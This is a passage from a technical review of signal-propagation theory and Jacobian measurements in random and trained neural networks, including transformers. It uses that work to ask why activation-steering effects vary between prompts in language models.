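The theory has mainly been tested on whether networks can learn. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers and various weight variances on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Training succeeded up to a depth of about six times the depth scale ξ. At χ = 0.9 that is about 57 layers, over which the difference signal shrinks by a factor of about 400. The same limit held for both datasets and for different training times and optimizers. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the number six. Dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers even when it switched off only 1% of neurons, as expected from the theory.

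Pennington and colleagues tested isometry separately from average gain by training 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10 that all started at χ = 1. Tanh networks with orthogonal weights and small signals learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks with all four optimizers they tried. They also tracked the singular values during training and found that isometry persisted for some time. The networks that learned fastest started with signals just large enough to make tanh slightly nonlinear, rather than with perfect isometry. According to a later review, *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), other researchers extended the method to convolutional image networks and trained models with 10,000 layers without the usual normalization steps.

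For residual networks trained on MNIST, Yang and Schoenholz could predict which weight variances would give the best test accuracy, but the quantity that predicted it depended on the activation function. For tanh, it was the growth of the gradient. For ReLU, the best networks pushed two inputs furthest apart without numerical overflow, even though their gradients with respect to activations exploded the most. The correlation between inputs did not predict performance in either case. A theory can therefore describe propagation correctly without identifying which of its quantities matters for a given purpose.

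These results are strong evidence that the theory describes networks at initialization. None of the experiments steered or patched a trained network, and none measured how the effect of one perturbation varies across inputs. The calculations also assume that the weights are drawn independently, but training makes them depend on the data and on one another.

### Does gain differ between inputs?

In the wide limit, the formula for χ depends on the input only through the signal length q. With tanh, all inputs reach nearly the same length within a few layers and have the same χ from then on. With ReLU, χ is σ_w²/2 for every input at every layer, because half of the neurons have slope 1 and half have slope 0 whatever the signal's length.

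The Jacobians still differ between two inputs, because the inputs activate different neurons and so put the slopes in different places. In a wide layer, however, the slopes occur in the same proportions for both inputs, which gives the two Jacobians nearly the same distribution of singular values. They therefore map a fixed vector v to vectors of nearly the same length, but not necessarily the same direction. If the variation in steering effects that Tan and colleagues measured comes from gain, mean-field theory predicts almost none of it.

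Skip connections are an exception because they carry the original activation forward, so differences in length last longer. In a tanh residual network, an input that starts with a longer activation pushes more neurons onto the flat part of tanh and so has a lower gain. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme exception, a ReLU that stays at zero until its input exceeds a positive threshold. At the edge of chaos, a signal slightly shorter than q* returns to q*, but a slightly longer one grows exponentially. In a network of finite width, random variation is enough to push signals above q*, and two inputs of almost equal length could then have very different gains. Most common activation functions don't have this problem, and capping the output of this ReLU makes the length stable again.

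The argument also assumes that v is unrelated to the weights. This is reasonable in an untrained network, since the weights are independent of any vector chosen beforehand. A real steering vector comes from the model's own activations, so it depends on the weights that later act on it. This matters in trained image networks. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) found that singular values differed only slightly between images, but that perturbations built to fool the network grew far more than random ones.

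### What finite width adds

Real layers are not infinitely wide, so gain fluctuates around the mean-field value. In a linear network with Gaussian weights, each layer multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by the average of n squared standard normal variables, where n is the width. This average has mean 1 and variance 2/n. The logarithms of these factors add up over d layers, so the logarithm of the squared gain has a variance of about 2d/n. ReLU raises the variance because it also switches neurons off at random. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for Gaussian weights at the edge of chaos the logarithm of the squared gain is approximately normal, with variance

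β = 5 · (1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + … + 1/n_d)

and mean −β/2. If all layers have the same width, β is five times the depth divided by the width. The range of gains in the table covers about two-thirds of random networks:

| Layers | Width | β | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.24 to 1.18 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.73 to 1.21 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 0.039 | 0.90 to 1.09 |

The last row is for a random ReLU network with the same depth and width as Llama 2 7B Chat, not for the model itself.

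In this result, Hanin and Nica fix one input and one perturbation and study how the gain varies over random draws of the weights, whereas transfer involves one set of weights and many inputs. In a linear network, the gain varies from one draw to the next, but the Jacobian is the same for every input, so the gain of a given vector doesn't vary between inputs. A ReLU network has different Jacobians for different inputs, so some of the fluctuation will differ between them. The theorem doesn't determine how much, because it gives the distribution of the gain at a single input, which is the same whether or not inputs share their fluctuations.

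Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, comes closer by distinguishing variation across draws of the weights from variation within one network. But the variation within a network is between entries of the Jacobian at a single input, each of which relates one input coordinate to one output coordinate. It therefore describes how unevenly the network responds to different directions at that input. Hanin leaves the joint distribution over a whole dataset for future work.

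Even if the fluctuations in gain were completely independent between inputs, they would be too small to explain steering effects that differ several-fold between questions. In a random network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, the gain on most inputs would be within about 10% of the average.

### Do two inputs respond in the same direction?

The part of the theory most relevant to sign is a recursion for the gradients of two inputs, which Schoenholz and colleagues derived because training should work better when similar examples produce consistent gradients. Going back one layer multiplies the average product of the two gradients' entries by

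χ_ab = σ_w² · E[φ′(u_a) φ′(u_b)]

while it multiplies the mean square of each gradient by χ. The cosine between the two sensitivity vectors is therefore multiplied by χ_ab/χ at each layer. This ratio is 1 if both inputs put every neuron at the same slope, and less than 1 otherwise.

One can use this to estimate how often an arbitrary vector would transfer in a random network. Suppose the score is a fixed weighted sum of the final activation, so that at the last layer the sensitivity vectors of all inputs are identical. In a mildly chaotic network with χ = 1.1, χ_ab for two typical inputs might be about 0.9. The cosine then falls by a factor of 0.82 per layer and reaches 0.13 ten layers before the end. For a randomly chosen v, the probability that the effects on the two inputs have the same sign is

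1/2 + arcsin(cosine)/π

which is 54% in this case, only slightly better than a coin flip. A cosine of 0.5 would give 67%, and a cosine of 0.9 would give 86%.

In the ordered phase, all inputs end up with nearly the same activation, so χ_ab approaches χ and the cosine stops falling. Almost any vector then has an effect of the same sign on two typical inputs, but the effect is exponentially weaker the earlier the vector is added. Random networks therefore have a trade-off between strong effects and consistent ones, and transfer is best where different inputs produce nearly the same activation.

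This estimate probably understates how well real steering vectors transfer, since they are not random directions. We also can't use it to identify anti-steerable questions in a deep random network, because all pairs of typical inputs approach the same correlation c* and so have the same predicted cosine. In the first layers, correlations still differ from pair to pair, and the recursion predicts that pairs with more similar activations have more similar sensitivity vectors. We could test this in a trained model by comparing the cosine between activations with the cosine between sensitivity vectors across many pairs of prompts.

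## How does the theory change for transformers?

In a fully connected network, each input is a single vector, and the theory describes how the distance between two inputs changes with depth. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one per token, and attention mixes them at every layer. The theory therefore has to describe all the vectors together, which adds a variable for the similarity between tokens of the same prompt.

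### Attention makes tokens more alike

Suppose that all n activations in a prompt have length 1 after normalization and that every pair has cosine ρ. For each token i, attention computes a weighted average of the activations, with weights A_ij that add up to 1. It then multiplies the average by a matrix, but a random matrix with suitably scaled entries preserves lengths and angles on average. For two tokens i and k, this gives

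squared length of output i = ρ + (1 − ρ) · Σ_j A_ij²

dot product of outputs i and k = ρ + (1 − ρ) · Σ_j A_ij A_kj

If attention is uniform, every weight is 1/n and both expressions equal ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. The cosine is then 1, so a single layer makes all tokens identical. If each token instead attends to only one token, and no two attend to the same one, the first expression is 1 and the second is ρ, so the cosine is still ρ.

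When all tokens' activations point in the same direction, the activation matrix has rank one, so this state is called rank collapse. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) showed that attention-only networks approach it doubly exponentially with depth. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) showed that rank collapse at initialization hinders training. Skip connections slow the collapse because each token keeps a copy of its own activation. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) proved that, for a simplified attention block with random weights, the expected cosine between tokens rises with every layer and approaches 1, but more slowly in longer sequences.

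### The angle exponent and the gradient exponent

Feed-forward blocks can counteract the collapse. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) calculates the combined effect of attention and feed-forward blocks in random transformers with skip connections. It assumes that all tokens have the same squared length q and all pairs have the same dot product p, so two numbers describe the state however many tokens there are. Attention moves the cosine similarity p/q toward 1. The feed-forward block follows the recursion of Poole and colleagues and pushes similar tokens apart if its weights are large enough.

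The angle exponent λ_a is the logarithmic growth rate of 1 − p/q per layer when the tokens are nearly identical. If λ_a is negative, the tokens collapse onto one direction exponentially fast. If it is positive, they move apart until every pair has the same cosine below 1. If it is zero, the difference between them shrinks only as one over the depth. In an example where attention and the feed-forward block each contribute one-eighth of the squared length, the tokens collapse if the standard deviation σ_w of the feed-forward weights (in scaled units) is below about 2.

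The gradient exponent λ_g describes the Jacobian from the first layer to the last. The sum of its squared entries grows roughly as e^(λ_g·L) over L layers, so a random perturbation is scaled by a factor of roughly e^(λ_g·L/2). In a fully connected network, χ determines both whether inputs converge and whether gradients vanish. In a transformer, convergence has its boundary at λ_a = 0 and gradients have theirs at λ_g = 0, which gives four phases instead of two. The λ_g = 0 boundary lies at smaller feed-forward weights than the λ_a = 0 boundary. Between them, the tokens of a prompt become more alike while perturbations grow, so an edit won't necessarily fade just because the tokens are becoming more similar.

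Cowsik and colleagues found that the theory closely matched the average lengths and angles in random 16-layer transformers with 256 tokens of 64 dimensions. They then trained a 16-layer transformer to classify photographs of 101 kinds of food, from the Food-101 dataset, using many combinations of σ_w and skip-connection strength. The lowest loss reached rose as either exponent moved away from zero. Some networks with one exponent at zero still did badly, so both had to be near zero for a low loss. A formula that weights the exponents' absolute values and takes the larger fitted the final loss well, up to 4.6, the loss from guessing. They fitted the weights to these runs, and the task was image classification, but it is still impressive that two numbers computed before training account for so much of the result.

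However, both exponents are the same for every prompt, because they describe the collapsed state, which doesn't depend on the input. In the large-depth limit, they also don't depend on the number of tokens or the sharpness of attention, because once tokens are nearly identical it hardly matters which of them a token attends to. Prompts can only make a difference before the network reaches the collapsed state, and in the example above it gets close within about five layers. The formulas assume that every token can attend to every other, as in image models. Language models use a causal mask, which restricts each token to itself and earlier tokens. In simulations with the mask, both exponents were somewhat higher but depended on the weights in much the same way.

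### When attention fixes on single tokens

The calculation by Cowsik and colleagues requires that no single token dominate the attention weights. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) removes this restriction. Its theory covers a full transformer block at initialization, with self-attention, layer normalization, skip connections and a ReLU feed-forward block. It treats attention exactly using the Random Energy Model from statistical physics, which describes a system with many possible states whose energies are random. The softmax over tokens has the same form as the model's probability distribution over states, with attention scores in place of energies.

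Giorlandino and Goldt's theory has two regimes, depending on the variance of the query and key weights, which produce the attention scores. When the variance is low, each token attends to many others and their activations collapse into similar ones. The tokens stay distinct when the variance is high, but each attends almost entirely to a few others, which makes training unstable. They call this entropy collapse. For the low-variance regime, they calculate how strong the skip connection must be to preserve the signal. They combine these conditions into trainability diagrams, which show the initialization settings that avoid both failures for a given architecture.

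The Random Energy Model also shows how the boundary depends on the prompt. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores that one token gives to the n tokens it can attend to. As n grows, the largest score is about s·√(2 ln n), and a few tokens take most of the weight once

s > √(2 ln n)

Above this threshold, the sum of squared attention weights has an expected value of 1 − √(2 ln n)/s for large n. It is 0 if attention is spread over many tokens and 1 if it goes to a single token. Similar tokens get similar scores, and whatever their scores have in common cancels in the softmax. If all pairs of tokens have cosine ρ, the relevant spread is therefore s·√(1 − ρ), and the threshold for s rises accordingly:

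| Tokens in the prompt | Threshold for s if ρ = 0 | Threshold for s if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

With s = 4, the same random attention layer is in the concentrated regime for a prompt of 100 dissimilar tokens and in the spread-out regime for a prompt of 10,000. The change between regimes is gradual for real prompts, because the threshold is sharp only for infinitely many tokens.

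How an edit at one position spreads to other tokens depends on the attention pattern. If attention is uniform over n tokens, every other token receives 1/n of the change. If attention is concentrated, the few tokens that attend to the edited position receive nearly all of the change and the rest receive almost none. A patch could therefore have a strong effect on one prompt and none on another because a later token attends to the patched position only in the first.

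### How much an early edit grows

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculates how growth depends on the layer of the edit. The central quantity is the averaged partial Jacobian norm from layer l to layer l′,

(1/(n·d)) · E[sum of squared entries of ∂h_l′/∂h_l]

where d is the number of entries per activation, h_l stands for the activations at all n positions, and E is an average over random weights. It equals the mean squared gain of a random perturbation at one position, counting the changes it causes at every position.

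The result depends on the normalization. In a pre-LayerNorm transformer, which has the layout h + F(norm(h)) described earlier, every block adds a roughly constant amount to the squared length of the activation. Normalization divides by that length, so later blocks respond less and less to a perturbation of a given size. Block b multiplies the squared perturbation by about 1 + ζ/b, and from block b to the last block B the product is

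(B/b)^ζ

The exponent ζ is the share of the growth in squared length that comes from the feed-forward blocks. It is between 0 and 1, so growth follows a power law for any initial weights.

Some recent models replace LayerNorm with a function such as tanh or the similarly shaped error function, applied to each entry separately. The squared perturbation then grows as e^((√B − √b)/√λ), where λ depends on the weights. This growth is a stretched exponential, as in the tanh residual networks of Yang and Schoenholz, and is faster than any power law.

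For the standard initial weights of a common vision transformer, ζ is 2/3. Alekseev's large-depth formulas then give roughly these gains for an edit after block 8:

| Blocks in the network | Gain with LayerNorm | Gain with the error function |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 512 | 4.0 | 130 |

The choice of normalization makes little difference to the gain at 32 blocks, but at 128 blocks the gain is about three times as large with the error function as with LayerNorm. Even with LayerNorm, the theory predicts that an earlier edit grows more in absolute terms. But the activation grows faster than the perturbation, in proportion to √(B/b) from block b to block B. In the network with 128 blocks, the size of a perturbation added after block 8, relative to the activation, falls to 63% of its original value.

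This applies to an edit at one position. Steering often adds the same vector at every position, and Alekseev's recurrences give a different result if we start them that way. Averaging n identical perturbations doesn't shrink them, so attention amplifies the perturbation as well. Once the tokens are similar, the squared perturbation and the squared activation grow by the same factor per block, so the perturbation keeps its relative size. In a random transformer, a vector added at every position should therefore persist better than a patch at one position, and the gap should widen with depth.

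### Tokens as particles

*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies where tokens end up if attention keeps pulling them together. It treats tokens as moving particles, with depth as time and the same weights at every layer. It proves that the tokens tend to form clusters whose positions depend on the initial tokens. The type of limit depends on the value matrix, which transforms what attention collects. A follow-up, *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), proves exponentially fast convergence if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

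In the simplest version, tokens lie on a sphere and each moves toward the attention-weighted average of all tokens. If they are already close together, a small displacement δ_i of token i follows

dδ_i/dt = (average of all δ_j) − δ_i

The average displacement stays constant, and every token's displacement approaches it. Moving one of n tokens by ε therefore eventually moves the whole cluster by ε/n. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) explains that each token interacts with the others only through their overall distribution, which one token among thousands barely changes.

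A causal mask changes this outcome because the first token can attend only to itself. In this model, the first token therefore never moves, and the others converge to it. A change to the first token is eventually copied to all the others, while a change to any later token disappears. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the same asymmetry using graphs. The first token can influence every other token, but the last token, which alone produces the next word, can influence only itself.

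Real networks probably never collapse to a single cluster. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that this collapse happens eventually but seldom observes it in simulations, where the tokens form several clusters that persist for a very long time. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, prove that such long-lived states also occur with very many tokens, and that the sharpness of attention determines their structure. With several clusters, the effect of an edit should depend on its size in a way that a gain can't describe. A small displacement within a cluster fades, but one large enough to move the token into the range of another cluster makes it end up there instead. Results for infinite depth are also of limited use for real models, which have between 6 and about 100 layers, as Farid (2026) points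 out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

Trained models also seem to counteract the mixing. They often direct much of their attention to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues from theory and experiments that sinks prevent excessive mixing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token has unusually small value vectors, so it adds very little to the tokens that attend to it. An edit at the first position may therefore spread less in a trained model than the causal mask alone would suggest. The paper also finds that sinks tend to weaken in longer sequences, so mixing again depends on the prompt.

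### What could differ between prompts

Three quantities in these theories vary from prompt to prompt: how similar the tokens are, how concentrated attention is, and how many tokens there are.

Alekseev's recurrences predict that perturbations grow less when the tokens are more alike. Similar tokens cancel less when attention averages them, so attention adds more to the residual stream, and the longer stream slows the growth of perturbations. For a random 32-block network with LayerNorm and the standard weights, I get a gain of about 3.2 from the first block to the last if the tokens start with an average cosine of 0.1, and about 2.6 if they start at 0.9. This large difference in similarity changes the gain by only about 20%, far less than the differences in steering effects between questions that Tan and colleagues measured.

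Alekseev came closest to testing such a prediction on individual inputs, running 120 small photographs through an untrained vision transformer with 128 blocks. For each photograph, Alekseev measured the average squared length of the activations and the average dot product between positions before the first block, then calculated the expected Jacobian norms from these two numbers. In the middle and deep blocks, the calculated and measured norms typically differed by a factor of less than 1.25.

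This is good evidence for the theory, but weaker evidence that it can rank inputs. If all photographs have similar norms, a single prediction for all of them would also have a small error. Alekseev found that the differences between photographs in both input statistics fade with depth, and that a curve calculated from typical values describes the deeper blocks well. The theory was less accurate in early blocks. In the LayerNorm model, the first few blocks determine the overall scale for perturbations at the input, and the theory mispredicted that scale. The inputs therefore differ most where the theory is least reliable. Each measured norm was an average over eight sets of random weights, whereas transfer concerns one fixed set.

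For language models, *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also includes the correlation between input tokens in its formulas, but uses those formulas to keep the size of outputs and gradients constant. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) studies differences between prompts directly, by appending the same long text to two different prompts and examining how the effect of the difference fades. It predicts that the rate of fading depends on the architecture and the length of the prompt, but not on whether the prompts differ by one word or are in different languages. A larger difference should only have a larger effect at the start. If so, prompt length would predict how long the effect of a prompt edit lasts better than content would.

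None of these papers compares token similarity, attention sharpness or prompt length with the effect of a steering vector on individual prompts in a trained language model. Such a test would take fairly little compute, since one forward pass provides all three quantities.

Even if the test succeeded, it would mainly help to predict the size of the effect. The theories leave out a part of attention that could change its direction. If an edit raises the attention score of token j by a small amount η, the output of attention changes by

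η · A_ij · (v_j − o_i)

where v_j is what token j contributes and o_i is the current average. The direction depends on the content of token j, so the same steering vector could shift attention toward a token that supports the desired answer in one prompt and toward one that opposes it in another. Cowsik and colleagues neglect this term because it becomes negligible in wide random networks. In a trained model, the query and key weights have learned to respond to particular directions, and a steering vector may well lie along one of them.

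## Do trained language models amplify or damp a small perturbation?

Gains calculated for random transformers may not hold after training, when the weights are no longer independent. Several groups measured Jacobians in trained language models in 2025 and 2026. They found that a single layer can stretch some perturbations many times over, but the whole network stretches them far less than one would expect from its individual layers. Whether a perturbation grows depends mainly on its direction. It also depends on whether one measures its length relative to its original length or to the activation it was added to.

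### Inside one block

Jaca and colleagues give the most detailed account of a single block. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and activations of 1,536 numbers. They got qualitatively the same results with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

The feed-forward block in this model multiplies two transformed copies of its input x:

output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

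W_gate, W_up and W_down are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. By the product rule, the Jacobian has one term for each factor:

J = W_down [diag(s) W_up + diag(d) W_gate]

Here s is SiLU(W_gate x), d is W_up x times the slope of SiLU at W_gate x, and diag turns a vector into a diagonal matrix. Both s and d depend on the input, so J does too. The largest singular value of J was above 1 in every layer. The mean of its squared singular values, which is the average factor by which J multiplies the squared length of a random perturbation, was above 1 in all but the first few layers and rose toward the end of the network.

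This mean plays the same role as χ in the theory of random networks, and Jaca and colleagues derive a similar formula for it. They assume that cross terms between different neurons cancel and that all neurons have weights of about the same size:

mean squared gain ≈ F_down · (F_gate · mean of d² + F_up · mean of s²)

Each F is the sum of the squared weights in one matrix, suitably scaled. The formula tracked the exact value across the network, with the largest errors in the second and third layers, where a few tokens lined up with the direction the block expands most and inflated the measured average. This is good evidence that mean-field reasoning can still hold after training, at least for one block at a time. But the formula also depends on s and d, which come from running the model on a particular text, so Jaca and colleagues go too far when they call it a weight-only diagnostic. In the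 theory of random networks, the equivalent quantities can be calculated in advance.

Attention responds to a perturbation in two ways. Let X hold the activations at all positions, A the attention weights, and W the product of the value and output matrices. A small change δX alters the output of one attention head by

(δA) X W + A (δX) W

The first term is routing, where the perturbation changes which tokens the head attends to. The second is mixing, where the attention weights stay the same and the head averages the changed activations. An average is never longer than the longest vector in it, so mixing can't stretch the change at any position by more than W does. Routing can stretch it more. The routing term is zero only if each token puts all its attention on one other token. In this model, the entropy of attention, which measures how widely it is spread, was between 0.4 and 0.8 of its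 maximum, so the routing term was never zero.

The largest singular value of the attention Jacobian for the whole sequence was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as √N, where N is the number of tokens. Jaca and colleagues connect this growth with routing, but mixing could also produce it. If all N tokens attend only to the first one, a change of length 1 at the first position reaches all N positions. Its total length is then √N, although its length at each position is still 1.

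The model normalizes activations with RMSNorm, which divides an activation x by its root-mean-square size S. The Jacobian of this step is

(1/S) · (I − x xᵀ/|x|²)

The part in brackets removes the component of the perturbation along x, because lengthening an activation doesn't change its normalized version. The factor 1/S then shrinks the rest if S is above 1. LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, behaves similarly. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that LayerNorm gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), and that its Jacobian is ten times smaller at the second vector.

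Finally, the skip connection adds the original perturbation δ to the block's response r. The squared length of the sum is

|δ + r|² = |δ|² + |r|² + 2 δ·r

Suppose normalization divides the length of a perturbation δ by S = 10, and the feed-forward block then doubles it. The result, r, is 0.2 times as long as δ. The perturbation in the residual stream grows by only 2% if r is at right angles to δ, grows by 20% if r points along δ, and shrinks by 20% if r points against δ. A block whose own Jacobian is clearly expansive can therefore have little effect on a perturbation in the residual stream, or even reduce it.

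### From the first layer to the last

Jaca and colleagues also made small changes to one token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and measured the resulting difference after each of the 28 layers. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers.

In the middle layers, the length of the difference was proportional to the initial length raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A linear response would give an exponent of 1, so doubling one of these perturbations almost exactly doubles its effect. This supports the first-order formula for the effect of an intervention, but only for tiny changes. Most of the experiments used perturbations with a length of about 0.0004, which is not far above the rounding error of 16-bit numbers. Steering vectors are far larger.

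The early growth fits the theory of random transformers, in which later blocks respond less because the activation has grown. A measurement in Llama 3.1 8B from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, supports this explanation. They split each layer's Jacobian into the identity matrix, which comes from the skip connection, and a remainder, which comes from attention and the feed-forward block. The ratio of the remainder's Frobenius norm to that of the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. If a layer's response is on average at right angles to the perturbation, an early layer multiplies the length of a random perturbation by about 3.7, and a late layer by about 1.2.

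The shrinking in the last layers is harder to explain with the theory. By the formula for |δ + r|², a layer can shorten a perturbation δ only if r points partly against it. With random weights, r is as likely to point along δ as against it, so the average squared length can only grow. The last layers of the trained model must therefore have learned to cancel part of the difference between two inputs. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the model is settling on a next token in these layers.

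### Normalization and the edge of chaos

Normalization is probably much of the reason perturbations don't grow further. An attention head computes its weights from products of activations, then applies those weights to the activations. Without normalization, the head's sensitivity therefore grows with the square of the activations' size. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) reports training runs of a 12-layer GPT-2 with and without normalization. Without it, instability appeared to come mainly from the sensitivity of attention rather than from growth in the activations themselves. In theory, normalizing only the input to the queries and keys makes this sensitivity grow in proportion to the activations' size instead of its square.

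The growth of activations also depends on where the normalization is placed. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives explicit limits on this growth for trained transformers.

The most direct evidence for the edge of chaos comes from models that apply the same attention layer repeatedly. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025), the Lyapunov exponents of these models clustered around zero when the models had normalization layers. The accurate models had a largest exponent of about 0.1, slightly on the chaotic side. At that rate a perturbation grows little in one step, but over 32 steps it grows by a factor of e^3.2, or about 25. Ordinary language models have different weights in every layer, so this result applies to them only by analogy.

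### How many directions get through?

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They multiplied the layers' Jacobians to get one matrix for the full depth and calculated its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

where σ_i are the singular values. If k of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k.

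In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma, it was 5.9 over 42 layers. OLMo's developers also published its weights from before training, and with those the full-depth effective rank was 326, compared with about 42 at the end of training. Because the calculation kept only the 512 strongest directions for Llama and for OLMo's full-depth products, the figures of 436 and 326 are probably too low, and the real drops in effective rank are probably larger.

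A low effective rank doesn't mean that perturbations shrink, because it depends only on how uneven the singular values are and not on their overall scale. Suppose a network passes on seven of 4,096 directions, each with gain s, and erases the others. The seven directions hold on average 7/4,096 = 0.17% of a random perturbation's squared length, or about 4.1% of its length. The gain of a random perturbation is therefore about 0.041s:

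| Gain s in the seven directions | Gain of a random perturbation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.1 |

With s = 24, random perturbations roughly keep their length, but a steering vector in the span of the seven directions would become 24 times as long.

Fernando and Guitchounts write that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end", but survival is a matter of degree. If the other 4,089 directions had a gain of 0.1 instead of 0, the effective rank would still be only about 8. A steering vector outside the leading directions could then still have an effect, especially if it is long.

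### Why the rank collapses

The collapse comes largely from non-normality. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, yet it maps (0, 1) to (4, 1), which is about four times as long. Its singular values are 4.24 and 0.24, and its effective rank is 1.02. Replacing the 4 with 0 gives the identity matrix, which has the same eigenvalues, but its singular values are both 1 and its effective rank is 2.

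Any square matrix takes this triangular form in suitable perpendicular axes (possibly with complex numbers), with the eigenvalues on the diagonal. A matrix is normal if all entries above the diagonal are then zero, as they are for symmetric matrices and rotations. Fernando and Guitchounts put every layer's Jacobian into this form, multiplied the entries above the diagonal by a factor c, and recalculated the full-depth product:

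| Model | c = 0 | c = 1 (unchanged) | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models. In the untrained OLMo, changing c made almost no difference. The arrangement of the non-normal part's entries matters as well as their size. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced that part in Llama with a random matrix of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216.

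The paper's conclusion that removing non-normality "largely dissolves" the bottleneck seems too strong for Llama and Gemma, where an effective rank of 40 to 45 is still only about 1 to 1.5% of the available dimensions. The experiment changed only the multiplied matrices, not the running model, so it doesn't show how the model would behave without non-normality.

They also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues were complex in every layer, which they interpret as a sign that the network rotates information. This is weaker evidence about training, because a real 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent normal numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so about 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

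### Averages and single inputs

The effective ranks probably describe Jacobians averaged over many inputs, which may not resemble the Jacobians for any real input. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over the 1,000 passages before altering the non-normal part. Without the alteration, the product of these averages has an effective rank of 7.1 in Llama, close to the main result of 6.7, so the main result presumably comes from averages too.

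They also ran each activation through the layer on its own, without the other tokens of its passage. With only one token, attention always gives it a weight of 1, so the routing term is zero and nothing arrives from other positions. This setup leaves out much of what makes a transformer's Jacobian depend on the prompt.

Averaging Jacobians across inputs can lower or raise the effective rank. Suppose the Jacobian for one input leaves every vector unchanged, and the Jacobian for another reverses the second coordinate. Both preserve all lengths, but their average erases the second coordinate. Now suppose one Jacobian keeps only the first coordinate and the other keeps only the second. Each has rank 1, but their average has rank 2. A low effective rank of the average can therefore mean that the Jacobians all erase the same directions, or that perturbations have opposite effects on different inputs,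 which would be bad for transfer.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in each of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts included news, poems, recipes, code and text in several languages. When they plotted the singular values, the average Jacobian's values differed from those of the individual Jacobians in all four models.

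Still, the bottleneck is unlikely to come from averaging alone. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) studies single inputs by freezing the attention weights, the gates in the feed-forward blocks and the divisor in each normalization step. This makes the model a linear function that reproduces its original output almost exactly, and the function's matrices also have very low rank. However, the matrices differ for every input, and because those components are frozen, they don't describe the model's response to a small perturbation. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) similarly reports that a small number of directions at layer 12 account for most of the gain to the output in an averaged Jacobian of Gemma-2-2B.

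Trained models therefore probably respond strongly to only a few directions on any given input. The measurements so far don't show whether these directions are the same across inputs.

### What changes during training

Farid measured stretching at different stages of training in Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints. Using eight prompts of 16 tokens, he estimated how much each layer, and the network as a whole, stretches its most stretched direction. He then calculated the coherence between layers, which is the logarithm of the whole network's stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' stretches. Coherence equals 1 if each layer maps its most stretched direction exactly onto the next layer's.

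| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch per layer, relative to growth of the activation (log) | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Stretch of the whole network, divided by number of layers (log) | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence between layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

During training of the 70M model, the amount a typical layer stretched its most expanded direction, relative to the growth of the activation, rose from about twofold to about tenfold. The figure for the whole network stabilized after less than 3% of training, but the layers kept expanding perturbations more until the end.

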